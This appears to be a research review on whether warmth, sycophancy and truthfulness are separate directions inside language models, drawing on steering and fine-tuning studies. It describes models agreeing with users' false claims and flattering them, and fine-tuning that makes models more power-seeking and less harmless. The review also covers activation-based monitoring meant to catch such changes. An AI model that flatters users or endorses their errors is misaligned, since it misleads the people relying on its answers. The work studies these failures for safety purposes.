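In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna* that it had trained these two cheaper models with methods similar to those behind its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and that this had given them Astra's advances in factuality and alignment. If the cheaper models are also smaller, which OpenAI doesn't disclose, this supports the view that good training methods can make up for fewer parameters. However, this is a company's description of its own products, not a controlled comparison.

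OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on hallucinations, which reports tests of the model on cases that users had flagged. The October update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna has a section with the same title. Tests like these can show whether one release makes fewer errors than another, but not how much accuracy a model lost by being given a new personality, because the releases differ in too many other ways.

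The latest OpenAI models also show that training can make a model more intelligent without improving its manner. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called them very smart but said the company had more work to do on making them "nice to work with". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most feedback on Astra was negative, and that the model could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted. Altman promised to prioritize the models' manner in upcoming releases.

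## Whether tone and truthfulness are separate inside larger models

Much of the disagreement about size depends on how a model represents tone and truth. If it represents them separately, training can make it warmer without changing its answers, but if the two overlap, changing one will tend to change the other. Researchers have found that praise, agreement and truthfulness are largely separate inside the models they tested, but that warmth and sycophancy overlap in at least one small model. Much less is known about how these relationships change with size.

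### Directions and steering

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token in each. Researchers treat such a list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions and look for directions in that space that correspond to traits. To find a warmth direction, for example, they average the activations for warm replies, do the same for cold replies, and subtract:

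*w* = mean(warm) − mean(cold).

Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the activations *h* while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *αw*.

A positive *α* should make the replies warmer, and a negative one colder. If both happen, the direction helps cause the behaviour and isn't just correlated with it.

The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the warmth and sycophancy directions are 60 degrees apart. Pushing the model 2 units along the warmth direction then also moves it 2 × cos 60°, or 1 unit, along the sycophancy direction. If the directions were at right angles, the push would not move the model towards sycophancy at all.

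Overlapping traits can still be separated. In the same example, a push of (1, −0.58) adds 1 unit of warmth and no sycophancy, because 1 × 0.5 − 0.58 × 0.87 is about zero. This push is about 15% longer than the direct one. For directions at an angle *θ*, it is 1/sin *θ* times as long, or twice as long at 30 degrees. Separation is impossible only when the directions coincide exactly. But nothing in training favors the longer push unless something in the data discourages sycophancy.

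### Agreement, praise and truth

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate directions for agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user excessively. They used arithmetic and simple facts that the models reliably knew, and independently varied whether the claim was true and whether the reply praised the user. In one example, a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and the reply calls the user brilliant and gives the answer as 5.

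In Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with false claims and agreeing with true claims were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The model apparently represents agreement in general first and distinguishes the two kinds only later. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions in every layer.

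The researchers then steered three models along each direction. The table shows the average change over all layers, in percentage points. A layer counts as selective if steering there changes the intended behaviour by at least 3 points and by at least three times as much as it changes the other behaviours.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another | Selective layers |
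|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | False agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | True agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | True agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |
| Qwen3-30B | False agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | True agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
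| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |

This is good evidence that a model can flatter a user without also accepting the user's mistakes. But flattery is only one part of a friendly manner, and Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test others, such as emotional validation. The effects were also much smaller on harder questions. On a set based on TruthfulQA, Qwen3-30B agreed with users' misinformation 49.8% of the time. Pushing the model strongly away from false agreement lowered this rate by only 4.5 points, and pushing it towards or away from praise changed the rate by just 0.2 points.

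A model's ability to answer correctly also seems partly separate from its tendency to keep a correct answer when a user challenges it. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering a model towards factual accuracy improved its answers but did little to stop it from changing them under pressure from the user. Steering against sycophancy greatly reduced those changes and barely affected accuracy otherwise. The two steering directions had an average cosine of −0.22, but about a third of the most important attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) were the same for both. This partial separation could help explain why the Oxford warmth training made Llama-8B more sycophantic but hardly less accurate on plain questions.

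Other experiments have found less separation. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a direction meant to capture sycophancy captured agreement in general. Steering against it reduced agreement with true statements about hard facts by 30% when the question was worded neutrally, but by only 3% when the wording was casual.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports a similar problem in the opposite direction. Strong steering towards sycophancy made models answer "Agree" even when the user's stated views made "Disagree" the sycophantic answer. The examples used to find a steering direction may explain part of this conflict. Vennemeyer and colleagues contrasted false agreement with true agreement, which makes it easier to find a direction specific to falsehood.

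### Warmth and sycophancy

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of warmth with sycophancy. Recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, wrote 1,000 sets of five replies, ranging from very cold to very warm. The facts and the degree of agreement with the user had to stay the same within each set. In 503 of the sets, the correct reply contradicted the user's belief, and an automated review found no reply at any level of warmth that endorsed the belief. Strong models can therefore correct a user firmly in a very warm tone, at least when instructed to do both.

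Ogasawara and colleagues used the warmest and coldest replies to find a warmth direction in a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B Chat. They then measured how often the steered model preferred a sycophantic answer to a non-sycophantic one, and a warm answer to a cold one.

| Steering | Sycophantic answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
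| More warmth and less sycophancy | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| The same, with the overlap between directions removed | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Steering the model to be warmer did not make it more sycophantic, but the steering added only 4.5 points of warmth, and the model was already sycophantic 85% of the time, which left little room for an increase. Making the model less sycophantic, however, more than halved its warmth.

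Overlap alone can't easily explain this difference, because the angle between two directions is the same whichever one the researchers push along. Removing the overlap also recovered only part of the lost warmth. Ogasawara and colleagues conclude that the model's representations of the two traits are entangled in ways that a single shared direction does not capture.

The result suggests that training a warm model to be less sycophantic may also make it colder. Anthropic reported something similar for Claude Sonnet 5, which was less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more discouraging. However, like the PaLM experiments, the steering experiment measured sycophancy with opinion questions about language research, so it doesn't show whether warmth and factual accuracy overlap.

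Changing a model's manner can also change how readily it agrees. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models towards critical roles and found that they became less sycophantic, even though the steering directions weren't designed to affect sycophancy.

The kind of emotion may matter too. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found directions for valence (unpleasant to pleasant emotion) and arousal (calm to excited) in Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Steering the models towards excitement made them more sycophantic on three benchmarks, and steering them towards calm made them less so. Steering towards pleasant emotion had mixed effects. An excitable personality might therefore carry more risk than a gentle one, though the researchers steered the models rather than training them to have either personality.

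Sun and colleagues suggest that some of these effects come from word choice. Words that often begin a refusal, such as "sorry", lie in a different emotional region from words such as "sure". Pushing the model towards excitement can make "sure" more likely without changing what the model represents as true. They also note that researchers at Anthropic found a similar circular arrangement of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so this structure probably isn't limited to small models.

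### What changes with size

The best-known evidence that larger models represent truth differently comes from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They gave three LLaMA-2 models simple true and false statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the 7B model, activations for number comparisons grouped by superficial features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both.

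The larger model thus had a more general representation of truth. This could make it safer to tune, because a developer would have one direction to protect instead of many, or more dangerous, because a push against that direction might make answers on every subject less accurate. Marks and Tegmark did not study tone, so their results don't show whether warmth training would produce such a push.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of how truth directions form. When true statements tend to appear together in training text, keeping track of truth helps a model predict what comes next. The researchers' one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and later learned to distinguish true statements from false ones. If warmth and softened facts often appear together in human writing, a model might learn to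 link them in a similar way, but the researchers did not test this.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same arrangement of agreement and praise in five models, from Qwen3-4B to Llama-3.3-70B. Even the 4B model separated these behaviours, so a model does not need to be large to do this. The steering results seem to favour the larger model, since Qwen3-30B had a larger share of selective layers than Qwen3-4B for all three behaviours.

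But that measure favours models that respond strongly to steering. Steering Qwen3-4B towards praise did not change the other behaviours at all, yet only 11% of its layers counted as selective, because praise itself often changed by less than 3 points. The researchers did not steer the 70B model, so the evidence for that size covers only the directions, not their effects.

*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest comparison of trait overlap between model sizes. It found directions for the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The average cosine between these directions was 0.215 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.146 in Qwen3.5-27B. By these averages, pushing a model 10 units along one trait would also move it along another, by 2.15 units in the smaller model and 1.46 in the larger.

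This is a fall of about a third within one family, which fits the idea that larger models keep traits further apart. Larger models usually have more dimensions, which could lower the cosines by chance, but by far too little to explain the fall in the Qwen models. Two random directions in *n* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*n*, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions and 0.011 for 8,192. Neuroticism is a more serious problem because it points away from some of the other traits. If the average counts those cosines as negative, it could also fall because the traits became more strongly opposed.

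The averages differed more between model families than between model sizes. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.090, well below the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, and Gemma-3-27B averaged 0.078. None of the five traits is truthfulness, and agreeableness only roughly matches warmth.

Post-training may shape these directions more than model size does. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added misleading cues to questions, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer or a false claim about what the model had answered before. In four of the five, the base version switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one less than 4% as often as the tuned version. In the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, the base version switched more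 often.

The activations of the base and tuned models differed in a similar way. In those four families, the base models' activations carried only a weak signal of whether a misleading cue would succeed, and the direction of that signal had a cosine similarity of 0.04 to 0.10 with the corresponding direction in the tuned model. Instruction tuning therefore seems to create much of the sycophancy direction rather than only strengthen an existing one.

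The behavioural gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Gupta and colleagues counted switches rather than the share of correct answers each model gave up. A base model that got fewer questions right in this format would have fewer correct answers to abandon. Yao and colleagues, who used different prompts, found that base models already deferred to users' claims. Even so, if a developer's training can create or reshape a sycophancy direction, warmth and sycophancy could overlap to very different degrees in two models of the same size.

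No published study appears to have measured the overlap between warmth and truthfulness across a series of model sizes. The Big Five comparison covers other traits, and the truth directions in LLaMA-2 come from models that were not tested for tone. Larger models may generalise more abstractly from warm replies, but an abstract idea of kindness could include either softening the truth or telling it gently, so this would not show whether tone and truthfulness are separate.

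### What fine-tuning does to separate traits

When researchers steer a model, they choose the direction. Fine-tuning moves the activations wherever the training examples lead, which may be along several directions at once. Researchers can measure this movement with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. According to Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Chen and colleagues used persona vectors in 2025 to monitor, predict and reduce the personality changes that fine-tuning causes. The movement along a trait direction *d* of length 1 is

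Δ*s* = (*h*after − *h*before) · *d*,

where the two *h* terms are a model's average activations on the same prompts before and after training. If warmth training moved a model along its sycophancy direction, a developer would have a warning before running any test of behaviour.

Nghiem and colleagues applied this method to seven traits, including honesty, helpfulness and sycophancy, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on material such as insecure code and harmful medical advice. Although each trait had its own direction, a single pattern of movement across all seven explained 78.6% of the variation between training runs. The models mainly became less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. One pattern still dominated after they corrected for overlap between the directions.

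The measurements also predicted behaviour well on three datasets that the researchers had not used to develop the method, missing 1.8% of the versions that had become dangerous and wrongly flagging 2.0% of the safe ones. But movement along a trait direction doesn't always mean that behaviour has changed much. In the Llama and Gemma models, harmless training on math problems moved the activations in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. The researchers also tried the method on two 14B models, but none of their datasets was designed to make a model warmer.

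The evidence from personality training is mixed. *Personality Vector* (2025) compared the activations of the original Llama-3.1-8B with those of versions trained to have different personalities. The activations differed clearly on a personality questionnaire but hardly at all on GSM8K math problems. This fits the Oxford finding that warmth training barely affected math scores. It is weaker evidence that tone and truthfulness are separate in conversations where a user is upset or mistaken, because both are relevant to the answer.

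In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) measured the overlap between warmth and compliance with harmful requests in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, before and after warmth fine-tuning. The average absolute cosine between the two fell in all four models.

| Model | Before warmth tuning | After warmth tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.846 | 0.029 |
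| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.049 | 0.021 |

Llama's high starting figure may be unusual, because the researchers used Llama's behaviour to find the compliance direction and Llama had little safety training. After tuning, all four cosines were close to those expected for unrelated directions. Yet two of the four models complied with harmful requests more often than before.

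These results are compatible, because the angle between two directions doesn't determine where training moves a model. A person can walk north-east even though north and east are at right angles. Similarly, fine-tuning can make a model both warmer and more compliant even if the model represents the two traits separately. The same reasoning applies to warmth and truthfulness, although compliance isn't the same as inaccuracy.

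Separate directions for warmth and truthfulness inside a model show that a developer could make it warmer without making it less truthful. They don't show that ordinary fine-tuning will do this. Training on warm replies that rarely correct the user does little to keep a model truthful as it becomes warmer, whereas including firm corrections in the data helps.

Keeping traits apart can also weaken the personality. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), forcing all the trait directions to be at right angles made steering much less effective. The researchers instead separated only pairs of directions with a cosine above 0.5, because some of the shared structure seemed necessary for coherent replies. If larger models have less overlap between traits, as results from the two Qwen3.5 models suggest, developers might be able to separate warmth from sycophancy in them without weakening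 the personality as much.
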